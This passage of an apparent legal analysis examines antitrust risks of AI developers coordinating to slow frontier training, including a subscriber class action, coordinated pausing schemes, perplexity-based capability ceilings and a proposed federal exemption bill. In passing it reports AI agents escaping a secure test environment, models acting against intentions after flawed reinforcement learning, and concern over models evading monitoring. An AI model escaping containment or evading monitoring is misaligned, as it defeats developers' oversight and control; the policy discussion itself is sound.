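Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. The plaintiffs can respond that Altman accepted the inspection system for a slowdown, and that competitors don't usually build such a system unless they expect to have something to inspect. That is a fair inference about where the companies were heading, but weaker proof that they had already agreed on a slower pace.

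Altman's later remark that OpenAI did not need to wait can be read in two ways. Amodei wanted a waiver before developers coordinated their pace, so the remark could be a decision to coordinate without one. But the Associated Press quotes more of the sentence, in which Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he wanted to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly, and accepted that the shift towards safety would have a cost. These reports suggest that he was instead promising safety work, which needs no exemption.

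I'd expect the defendants to put that second reading at the front of their motion, and it seems the more natural one.

Amodei's wording also gives each side some support. He proposed limits on the rate of progress, which is what the plaintiffs say the companies agreed to. But he wrote that some of this coordination would need government support, which nobody had given, and an offer that depends on a waiver is hard to accept before the waiver exists. The plaintiffs reply that OpenAI went ahead anyway.

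They also present the waiver request as "consciousness of antitrust risk". In their account, Amodei asked for permission because he knew the plan was coordination between competitors, and the companies showed their intent by proceeding without it. A judge might allow this evidence. The Supreme Court said in *Pennington* that lobbying that cannot itself be the basis of a suit may still help to show the purpose of other conduct, if the trial judge thinks it is relevant and not unduly prejudicial. But a person who asks whether something is legal may be waiting for an answer before doing it. The request shows that Amodei saw a legal problem with some kinds of coordination, but not that the companies had begun to coordinate.

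Gibson notes that Amodei was writing in a personal capacity. This will probably not help Anthropic much, since the essay made a commitment in the company's name and a chief executive appears to have considerable authority to act for the company. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held an association liable under antitrust law for the actions of people who had only appeared to act with its authority.

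### SpaceXAI and the private talks

The plaintiffs could be describing either of two agreements, and the evidence differs for each. One is a public agreement made on 12 September through the essay and the replies. It covers all four companies, but the replies were short and contained almost no terms. The other is a private agreement reached in the weeks before, when some of the companies were already talking. Competitors are more likely to settle details such as release dates in private, but nobody outside the talks has shown that these companies did.

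| Company | Public statement | Part in the talks Lehane confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed the plan and committed to evaluators | Yes |
| OpenAI | Altman matched the evaluator commitment and supported pacing | Yes |
| Google | Hassabis replied in agreement | Yes, through Google DeepMind |
| SpaceXAI | Musk posted "Dario is right" | Not among the companies he named |

SpaceXAI is in the best position of the four defendants. Hetzscholdt reports that the plaintiffs allege a working group had operated since July, but finds SpaceXAI less directly connected to it than the other three. If the judge thinks any agreement came out of private talks, the claim against SpaceXAI may rest on a three-word post.

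A company can join a conspiracy late, without attending every meeting or knowing every detail. Musk could have learned of a plan from the essay and had SpaceXAI join it. The plaintiffs would then have to show that SpaceXAI made a commitment, perhaps by changing its training plans soon afterwards. A judge could dismiss the claims against SpaceXAI and let the case continue against the other three defendants.

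### A slower pace, or only safety talks

Even if the companies agreed on something, the plaintiffs have to show that the agreement restrained competition. If the working group agreed only to share accident reports or test methods, each company could still train its next model on schedule. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse but still proposes a structure for safety talks.

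Safety talks can still raise antitrust problems. If the companies told each other when they planned to start their next training runs, each could compete less hard, knowing that no rival was about to overtake it. A court would normally judge such an exchange of information under the rule of reason, but it could also treat the exchange as evidence of an underlying agreement about timing.

An agreed limit on the rate of progress would be much more serious, and would resemble the carmakers' agreements to hold back pollution controls. Amodei's second stage includes such limits alongside common standards, but he gave no figures for the limits. A defendant can argue that companies don't agree to a limit without knowing what it is. The plaintiffs can respond that once competitors agree to move more slowly than they would under competition, they have agreed on what matters and can fill in the figures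 later.

The plaintiffs are right that an agreement can be illegal before anyone has worked out the details. Two shops that agree to raise prices have violated Section 1 even if they haven't yet chosen the prices. But those shops have agreed that both will act. "We should all slow down" might express that kind of agreement, or it might mean that the government should make everyone slow down. Several of the executives had been asking for such rules. The judge will have to decide whether the first meaning is plausible enough to justify opening the companies' files.

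If the plaintiffs prove an agreement on pace, they will presumably ask the court to apply the per se rule. The companies would answer that pacing is not stopping, as Altman wrote, and that an agreement to take adequate time over safety is too unfamiliar to condemn without examining its effects. That argument would be stronger for them than for companies that had agreed to stop entirely, but only if they could show what the extra time was for.

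### What the subscribers have lost so far

The plaintiffs sued six days after the executives posted the essay. Training a frontier model takes months, so it is hard to believe that the essay had already worsened the product subscribers were paying for. If the relevant agreement dates from July, it could have affected the product for about two more months, but the plaintiffs would still have to identify a model that was released late or was weaker because of it.

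This matters more to private plaintiffs than to the government, because a subscriber who wants damages must show an injury to their own business or property (the price of a subscription counts as property). The injury must also be of the kind that antitrust law exists to prevent. The Supreme Court settled this in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), in which the owners of some bowling alleys complained that a competitor had bought failing alleys and kept them open. The owners had lost money only because they faced more competition than they otherwise would have.

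The AI subscribers should be able to meet the second requirement. If competitors agreed to improve their products more slowly, the customers who got less for their money are the people Section 1 protects. A subscriber also could not escape the harm by switching from Claude to Gemini if both companies had slowed down.

The first requirement is the weak point of the damages claim. In *Bigelow v. RKO* (1946), the Supreme Court allowed a jury to make a reasonable estimate of damages when the defendants' wrongdoing had made an exact figure impossible. But this leniency applies only to the amount, so the plaintiffs still have to prove that they lost something.

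An injunction is easier to justify than damages because the Clayton Act lets a private plaintiff seek one against a threatened loss. A court that found an unlawful agreement could forbid the companies to carry it out, even if no model had yet been delayed. But it could not sensibly order them to race, and each company would remain free to slow down for its own reasons, so progress could slow even if the plaintiffs won the injunction.

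### A damages calculation

The following figures are invented and show only how the arithmetic works. Suppose the class contains 10 million subscribers who each paid $20 a month for six months. They paid $1.2 billion in total. Suppose also that a jury finds that the agreement made the subscriptions worth 5 per cent less than they would have been:

10,000,000 × $20 × 6 × 0.05 = $60 million

The court then trebles the loss to $180 million, and the defendants also pay the plaintiffs' reasonable lawyers' fees. An individual subscriber who paid $120 would have lost $6 and would recover $18 before deductions. A $6 loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, so the case makes financial sense only as a class action.

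The result depends heavily on the assumed loss of 5 per cent. With a loss of 1 per cent, the damages would be $12 million before trebling and $36 million after. To support a figure, the plaintiffs would first have to show which better model subscribers would have had, and when, and then put a dollar value on the difference. An economist might estimate that value by asking a sample of subscribers to choose between hypothetical plans, some with an older model at a lower price and some with a newer one at a higher price.

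The answers would vary a lot. A programmer might pay twice as much for a better model, while somebody who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails might not notice the difference. The companies would use this variation to argue against a single class. The Supreme Court held in *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013) that a class's method for measuring damages has to match its theory of what the defendants did wrong, so a survey about better models in general would not be enough if the companies had only delayed one release by a month.

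Some subscribers may be unable to join a class, because companies that sell to consumers often require them to arbitrate disputes individually. In *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), the Supreme Court enforced such a term in an antitrust case, although proving a single claim would have cost far more than the claim was worth. If one defendant's terms contain a valid clause of this kind, the class could lose that defendant's subscribers.

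### Joint liability

Members of an antitrust conspiracy are jointly and severally liable, so the plaintiffs can collect the whole judgment from any one of them. If SpaceXAI had 5 per cent of the subscribers in the invented example, its subscribers' losses would come to $3 million, or $9 million after trebling. But if the jury found that SpaceXAI had joined the agreement, it could owe the full $180 million.

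A defendant that paid more than its share could not make the others contribute. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a concrete company sued for price-fixing sought contributions from its alleged co-conspirators, and the Supreme Court held that federal law gave it no right to them. Companies can agree in advance to divide the cost, but competitors who deny having agreed on anything may be reluctant to sign such a contract.

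This puts pressure on defendants to settle. Suppose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic settle for a total of $60 million and SpaceXAI goes to trial and loses. Courts subtract settlements after trebling damages, so SpaceXAI would owe the remaining $120 million, more than thirteen times the trebled losses of its own subscribers. SpaceXAI may have the weakest link to the alleged talks, but it would still have a reason to settle early if the judge doesn't dismiss it from the case.

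Joint liability also makes it risky to join a pause only for appearances, because a developer that kept training at full speed would still be liable for what the other companies' customers lost.

These sums are small for companies of this size, but a longer slowdown, with more subscribers and a larger loss of value, would cost them more. Businesses that pay for access to the models could also sue, and some spend far more than $20 a month. Those businesses' customers would have a harder time suing, because *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977) generally limits federal antitrust damages to those who bought directly from a member of the conspiracy.

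### After September

The four companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the suit. Their later conduct may matter more than any comment would have. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. OpenAI can cite its own security failure as the reason for pausing, as it can for the July pause.

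Anthropic's next step is harder to classify. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

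The subscribers can now point to a specific, dated delay, which they lacked in September. They can argue that a company under intense competitive pressure would not stop for six weeks without a reason unless it expected its competitors to slow down too. But Amodei presented the measures as voluntary steps by Anthropic towards principles he wants to see in legislation, and a company may lawfully slow down because it thinks caution is right or hopes to set an example. If the other developers carry on at full speed, the delay will look like Anthropic's own, fairly expensive decision. Matching delays in January would be much better evidence for the plaintiffs, particularly if the other developers had found nothing wrong either.

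A dismissal might not end the dispute, because judges often let plaintiffs rewrite a complaint that falls short, and the subscribers could add the events of the autumn. If the case gets past *Twombly*, they would still have to survive a later request for judgment without a trial, which would require evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently.

Most of that evidence would be in the companies' files, especially in any notes of the talks that Lehane described. If an email showed that OpenAI postponed a training run because of a call with Anthropic the day before, the public posts would hardly matter. If the notes showed only engineers comparing cases of escaped agents and arguing about test methods, the subscribers would have a very weak case.

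## Pauses triggered by failed safety tests, and agreed ceilings on capability

The subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* are suing over an alleged agreement with no published terms. Other proposals for slowing AI are more specific. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a failed safety test should trigger a pause, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree to limit how capable their models may become. The legal risk of such proposals depends mostly on what the developers promise each other, and on whether customers lose a better model or only wait while someone checks it.

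### How a failed test would start a pause

Alaga and Schuett called their plan coordinated pausing. As Felstead sets it out in the 2025 paper, it has five steps:

1. **Test.** Evaluators check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. **Pause.** If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
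3. **Notify, and others pause.** The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models. They hold back related research too.
4. **Investigate.** Researchers study the dangerous capability, and the developers put precautions in place.
5. **Resume.** Developers restart only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

A developer that stops training after its own model fails a safety test has an independent reason to stop. The legal problem starts with the third step, when other developers stop too. Suppose Google's model proves very good at breaking into computers while Anthropic is halfway through training a model of about the same size. Under the scheme, Anthropic also stops, although its model hasn't failed a test.

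The safety reason for this is sound enough, since models of similar size and training tend to pick up similar skills, so Google's result is a reason for concern about Anthropic's model. But a plaintiff would say that Anthropic could run the same test on its own model and stop only if it failed. That would be less restrictive and keep most of the safety benefit, though not all of it, because tests can miss things and a half-trained model may acquire the skill a month later. Developers could reduce their legal risk by rewriting the third step so that a rival's failure obliges them to test rather than to pause.

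The developers would also have to define a "similar" model. If the term covers every frontier model, one failed test would stop the whole industry, and the scheme would be hard to distinguish from a flat halt.

### Four versions of the scheme

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to carry out the plan. In the first, developers promise nothing and pause only under public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust concern with this version because it involves no agreement.

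In the second version, the developers sign a contract to hire an outside tester, tell one another when a model fails, and pause certain work until it is safe to continue. Felstead considers this the riskiest version because a court could treat it as an output restriction and condemn it under the per se rule.

The third version replaces that contract with separate ones. Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's has. Felstead ranks this between the first two. Using separate contracts probably helps very little, because each developer would sign knowing that the others were signing, much as the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* each followed a plan they knew the others had received. It helps more that an outsider decides when developers must pause, based on objective tests that leave no room for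 discretion. Felstead thinks this might support an argument for the rule of reason.

Felstead also wonders whether the auditor could count as a standard-setting body. A 2004 amendment to the joint research statute guarantees such bodies the rule of reason for their standards work if their procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. But the amendment doesn't cover the companies that take part in the body, so it might protect the auditor without protecting the clients that promise to stop.

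In the fourth version a law requires the pause, and developers who obey it don't violate antitrust law.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run shows what a pause after a failed safety test can look like, although no failed test triggered it. In an essay excerpted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

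Besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build later ones. Customers keep all the models they already have.

Anthropic does not need a competitor's consent to delay its next Claude model. It chose the standard and the length of the delay, and it can change either without telling anyone. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants other AI companies to delay as well, but wanting this is lawful. It would be different if Anthropic had offered to extend the delay to March for any rival that matched it.

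OpenAI also acted alone when it paused training in September. It later said it had done so "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin, and argued that shared rules are needed so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Voluntary pauses usually have this weakness, which led OpenAI to propose a more binding arrangement.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published its proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future. They wanted developers to adopt two principles. The first was to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen the limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. The second was to require a developer to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold.

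So far, OpenAI has proposed the idea of a ceiling without saying where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Those terms are most of what a contract would need. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says that, commercially, "competition drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". Antitrust plaintiffs have made the same argument since the Sherman Act was passed in 1890, and they would certainly quote this passage.

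OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure. Eight days earlier, its chief scientist had published OpenAI's own scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

### What perplexity measures

Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every word that might come next. The score depends on the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came. If the passage has N words, and the model gave them probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

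perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose the model gives every correct next word a probability of one quarter. The logarithm of one quarter is about −1.386, so the average is also −1.386, and exp(1.386) is about 4. The model is as uncertain as someone choosing at random among four equally likely words. A model that gives one correct word a probability of one half and the next a probability of one eighth also scores 4, because the average logarithm is the same. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every correct word with certainty would score 1.

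AI researchers more often quote the loss from pretraining, the long first stage of training. This pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity (1.386 in this example), so the two contain the same information.

Real models predict tokens, which are often pieces of words, and each developer splits text differently, so scores are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has a perplexity of about 5.7, because the same total uncertainty is spread over fewer tokens. Developers who wanted a common limit would first have to agree on the test passages and the unit of measurement. Agreeing on these is fairly harmless by itself, and would resemble other industries' agreements on how to measure a product.

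### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. A Chinese news report on the post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), lists these drawbacks with his figures.

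Pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as programming and is rewarded for doing well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic's overall capability score was 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

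Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as good. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) makes the same point with the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Somebody could surely build such a model, and it would get a poor score because it would predict ordinary text badly.

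His last objection is that limiting only pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had admitted some of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress made outside pretraining. That progress can be large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity ceiling set at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of the improvement between them.

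Ivanov roughly estimates the effect in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their capability rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did for the best such models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

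These critics all see some use in the measure. Larsen and colleagues would support a perplexity limit but prefer other plans. Kaplan would track loss along with how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

### What the objections would do in court

An agreed perplexity limit would restrict the quality of models rather than their number, so developers might persuade a judge to apply the rule of reason. They would then have to show that the limit improves safety. A plaintiff could cite Kaplan's post, in which one of the companies the limit would bind explains that it stops weaker models before stronger ones and may encourage riskier training. That would make the limit awkward to defend as a safety measure. The plaintiff's economist could also use Ivanov's estimate to calculate how much progress customers had lost.

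A ceiling on the finished model's capability would do much more for safety than a ceiling on loss, because it would also cover reinforcement learning. But it would make the legal problem worse, because customers pay for finished capability. A developer that adopted Kaplan's additional measures as warning signs would face little legal risk, whereas rivals who agreed never to exceed a certain score would be limiting their product about as directly as they could.

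The legal risk also depends on what OpenAI means by common limits. According to Mowshowitz, Altman hoped that the field could agree to them. Kaplan describes the same proposal as something developers could do "individually". Kaplan's version is legally safer, because a limit that a developer sets for itself is not an agreement.

The limits are meant to be common, however, and if three companies announce the same number for the same period after weeks of discussing common numbers, a court may not believe that each chose it independently. In *Sugar Institute v. United States* (1936), American sugar refiners had agreed to announce their prices openly and to sell only at those prices. The Supreme Court did not object to the announcements, but it condemned the agreement to stick to them. An AI developer can likewise publish its limit, but it runs into legal trouble if it promises its rivals to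 keep to it.

### Limits on the product and rules of conduct

Developers can reduce the danger from a capable model without limiting its capability. Suppose experts start to worry when a model scores above a certain level on a test of biological skill. One rule could forbid developers to build any model that scores above that level. Another could allow such a model but require its developer to bring in outside testers, keep the model's files under tight security and publish the results. Both rules address the same danger, but only the first necessarily denies customers the more capable model.

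Antitrust law treats pauses triggered by failed safety tests more leniently than agreed ceilings on capability, because developers can still compete while following the testing rule. A developer that is good at testing can finish early and release its model before its rivals do, which gives developers a reason to be careful. Customers also learn something from the tests about what they are buying. Under a ceiling, by contrast, a developer that finds a safer way to build a more capable model gains nothing from it until everyone agrees to raise the limit.

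Six AI companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which is mostly about conduct. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it concerns internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. A company can do all of that without delaying its next training run. Joint testing need not limit development either. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, as Felstead recounts, and neither had to promise any restraint to do so.

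The line between a pause triggered by a failed safety test and an agreed ceiling on capability is not perfectly sharp, because any standard excludes the products that don't meet it. The Supreme Court acknowledged this in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). Steel companies had recruited about 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic electrical conduit, which competed with steel, and the proposal to allow it failed by four votes. The Court thought that private standards could benefit buyers if they rested on objective expert judgment and if the procedures kept interested companies from biasing the result, but packing the meeting met neither condition.

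Four leading AI developers who wrote a safety standard by themselves would have the same weakness, however good their intentions. For example, they could require that developers be able to withdraw any model after release. This requirement has an obvious safety purpose, but it would also exclude every company that lets people download its models, and those companies often charge much less.

A standard can also be a restraint of trade in itself. In *National Macaroni Manufacturers Association v. FTC* (1965), a bad harvest had made durum wheat scarce, and pasta makers agreed to mix it half and half with other wheat. The Seventh Circuit upheld the FTC's order against the agreement because the common recipe kept the manufacturers from bidding up the price of durum. A shared limit on how much computing power to use in training could hold down the price of chips in much the same way, even if developers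 called it a safety standard.

### When a conduct rule works as a ceiling

A rule that never mentions capability can still stop every developer from releasing a model. Developers might agree, for example, to release no model until outside testers have tried 10,000 times to get dangerous help from it and failed every time. If the best model in the world gives such help 30 times, nobody can release anything. The agreement is formally about testing, but its effect is a halt, and a judge would look at the effect. The plaintiff's case would be stronger still if emails showed that the developers knew nobody could pass.

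OpenAI's plan has this problem to a small degree. In the passage that Larsen and colleagues quote, Pachocki wants developers not to cross a limit until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a concrete milestone. Developers have a reason to compete to reach that milestone if it is a test that a good team could pass next spring, but if it depends on a scientific breakthrough that may take ten years, the limit is a ceiling with no known end date. It also matters whether "our" means one developer or all of them. A developer that reaches the milestone by itself should be free to go ahead, because if it has to wait for the others, it is no longer being held to a safety standard.

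Joint timing has the same effect. Developers can agree to complete a set of tests before release and leave each company to finish when it can. If they agree instead that nobody will release until all of them have finished, the slowest company sets the release date for all of them, as with the American carmakers' common dates for installing pollution controls. Notices between rivals therefore need some care. In the third step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, competitors learn that a model is dangerous, which they may need to know, but they also learn that a rival's next product will be late.

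Penalties for leaving can also turn a reasonable standard into a ceiling. If members can leave freely, a developer that thinks the tests have become absurdly strict can give notice, explain its reasons publicly and carry on. But it will stay and comply if leaving would cost it a billion dollars, or if it would lose access to a shared laboratory whose certificate all large customers demand.

### The designs compared

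| Design | What is limited | Who decides | What binds rivals | Likely legal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause, such as Anthropic's delay | One developer's own training | That developer | Nothing | None under Section 1, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Work on the failed model and similar ones | An outside tester, under terms the developers negotiate | A contract with each other | Probably the per se rule |
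| Shared auditor | The same work | The auditor, using fixed tests | Separate contracts with the auditor | Per se rule, with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
| Legal mandate | Whatever the law specifies | Lawmakers and regulators | The law | No violation for obeying it |
| Agreed perplexity limit | How well a pretrained model predicts text | The developers jointly, as far as anyone has said | A shared commitment, with no stated penalty | Per se rule or rule of reason, depending on how the judge treats a limit on quality |
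| Shared rule on testing, security or disclosure | How developers build and check models | Each developer, within the common rule | Membership terms or public pledges | Usually the rule of reason |

These tests assume that each design works as described. A testing rule with a threshold that no model can meet should be treated like the agreement to pause. If a shared auditor takes instructions from the developers it audits, the arrangement is no better than a contract between them.

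### Verification and penalties

Developers that have agreed to pause are tempted to cheat, and good inspection reduces the fine needed to deter them. Suppose, for illustration, that six months of secret training are worth $2 billion to a developer, which keeps that gain even if caught. With a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $20 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If inspectors raise that chance to 80 per cent, a fine of just over $2.5 billion is enough. Companies are unlikely to accept a $20 billion penalty clause, so a pause without good inspection would probably fail.

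The same clauses on inspection and fines would be a plaintiff's best evidence of an agreement, a problem Felstead calls "the real quagmire". The subscribers in *Buist* have to argue about what a three-word post meant. If the developers had signed a contract with inspection rights and a schedule of fines, the subscribers could point to its terms instead.

Penalties can also add to the violation. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers who objected to cheap copies had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked them. Their guild sent shoppers to look for copies, audited its members' books and fined those who broke the rules. The Supreme Court objected to the private enforcement itself, describing the guild as a kind of government outside the government. It also held that the FTC had been right to exclude the designers' evidence that copying was a real wrong.

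Expelling a member is easier to defend. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, because the cooperative seemed to lack market power or control over anything the member needed to compete. A safety body could probably expel a developer that lied to its inspectors, as long as the developer could still buy chips and sell models afterwards.

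Fines may also be hard to collect. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a buyer of onions refused to pay for them, arguing that the sale was part of a plan among onion dealers to keep supplies off the market. The Supreme Court held that he had to pay because selling onions is lawful in itself, but it said that courts should not enforce a promise if doing so would carry out the very conduct that the Sherman Act forbids. A promise not to train is much closer to that conduct than a sale of onions is. A developer that broke an unlawful pause could therefore argue that the agreement was illegal, and might owe its partners nothing. The members could get around this by depositing the money with an auditor in advance, but the deposit would be useful evidence for an antitrust plaintiff.

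Developers can get some verification without an agreement, for example from the outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the evaluators will also track figures such as the share of its research done by AI and how it divides its computing power. If Anthropic breaks a promise, the evaluators can say so, and the penalty is embarrassment. This may reassure rivals enough that they slow down a little for their own reasons.

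Even this gives competitors useful information. If the share of computing power going to training rose suddenly, they would know that a new model was coming, and Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Evaluators could reduce the risk by publishing such figures a few months late.

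## The 2026 request for an antitrust waiver, and other routes through government

Developers that want a binding pause without the legal risk need help from the government. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver, and members of Congress were already trying to pass an exemption. Other options range from a law ordering every developer to stop to a letter from officials saying they don't plan to sue. Some of these would protect an actual pause and others only conversations about one. They also bind different people, so a promise from federal officials would not stop a state attorney general or a customer from suing.

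### What the companies asked for

Amodei requested what he described as a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations between competitors. Taken literally, this would protect a meeting at which OpenAI and Anthropic discussed how they might slow down, but not the slowdown itself. If they agreed at the meeting not to start any large training run before June, a plaintiff could still sue over that agreement.

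Others understood Amodei to want more than a waiver for conversations. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, described him as requesting permission to coordinate a slower pace. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This wider reading fits the rest of Amodei's plan better, because the plan included limits on the rate of progress, which a waiver for conversations would not cover.

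Sam Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting on safety work. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had for years called for government action and suggested that antitrust concerns hindered cooperation on security. Anthropic had earlier asked regulators only to explain what current law allows, a much smaller request than an exemption.

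Antitrust concerns deter even cooperation that would not slow anyone down. American developers accuse Chinese ones of industrial-scale distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. Lawyers who are that cautious about a joint defence against copying are very unlikely to approve a joint halt to training.

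### The exemption in Congress

Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, so legislators often attach unrelated proposals to it. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. Negotiators seem to have dropped it later. In June, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed similar wording, apparently for the House version of the bill.

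On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a separate bill. Latta and George Whitesides, a Democrat, sponsored it in the House. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no Senate action after its introduction, and no version appears to have become law by early December.

The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against China. A one-page summary from Senator Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), begins with distillation, saying that Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. The summary might give readers the impression that the bill was about sharing lists of suspicious accounts.

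The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), goes much further. Its first exemption covers companies that exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks. Its second covers pause agreements, since it applies to companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce those risks by delaying or limiting the training, release or use of AI.

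Latta's June wording was less clear on this point. In the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the second exemption covered companies that exchange information or assistance to coordinate "strategies" for delay. A plaintiff could have argued that this let developers plan a pause together but not carry one out. The July bill removes that ambiguity by naming agreements.

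### What the July bill would require

Suppose four developers want to halt large training runs for six months because they fear that AI is about to improve itself faster than people can control it. They would have to do the following:

1. **Name a listed risk.** The bill covers six, including help with biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and self-improvement that creates a substantial risk of one of the other dangers. The four developers could probably rely on the last of these. They could not pause to protect jobs, because the bill doesn't list unemployment.
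2. **Notify the Justice Department beforehand.** The notice must describe the specific risk and the scope of the halt. The developers would not need to wait for an answer.
3. **Prove their purpose if somebody sues.** They would have to show that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill defines this to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served any other purpose.

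The last condition is the hardest to meet. A halt would save each developer a lot of money on training and keep its existing models competitive for longer. The developers could say these were side effects, not purposes, but a jury might disbelieve them if it saw an email from a finance director welcoming the savings. The developers would then be subject to ordinary antitrust law again, including treble damages.

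If the developers did prove their purpose, the exemption would block damages claims by almost everyone, including federal enforcers, state attorneys general and customers. It would cover state claims because it borrows its definition of the antitrust laws from a 2015 cybersecurity statute, which includes state antitrust law where that law is consistent with federal law. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the pause by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the overall risk, for instance because a Chinese developer would use the six months to take the lead.

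Latta's version gave officials more power over the companies. The exemption would not have applied if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or restraining competition unreasonably. Companies would have had little reason to trust an exemption that officials could remove on their own judgment. The July bill is safer for companies because the Attorney General has to persuade a judge.

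The proposed statute is also rather loose for one that would legalise output restrictions. It sets no maximum length for a delay and does not require an independent tester to confirm the danger. It also bars the government from publishing the companies' notices, so customers might learn of a pause only if the developers announced it. Felstead had suggested a tighter exemption in the March article *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, one that tied output restrictions to specific safety triggers.

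### How the administration answered

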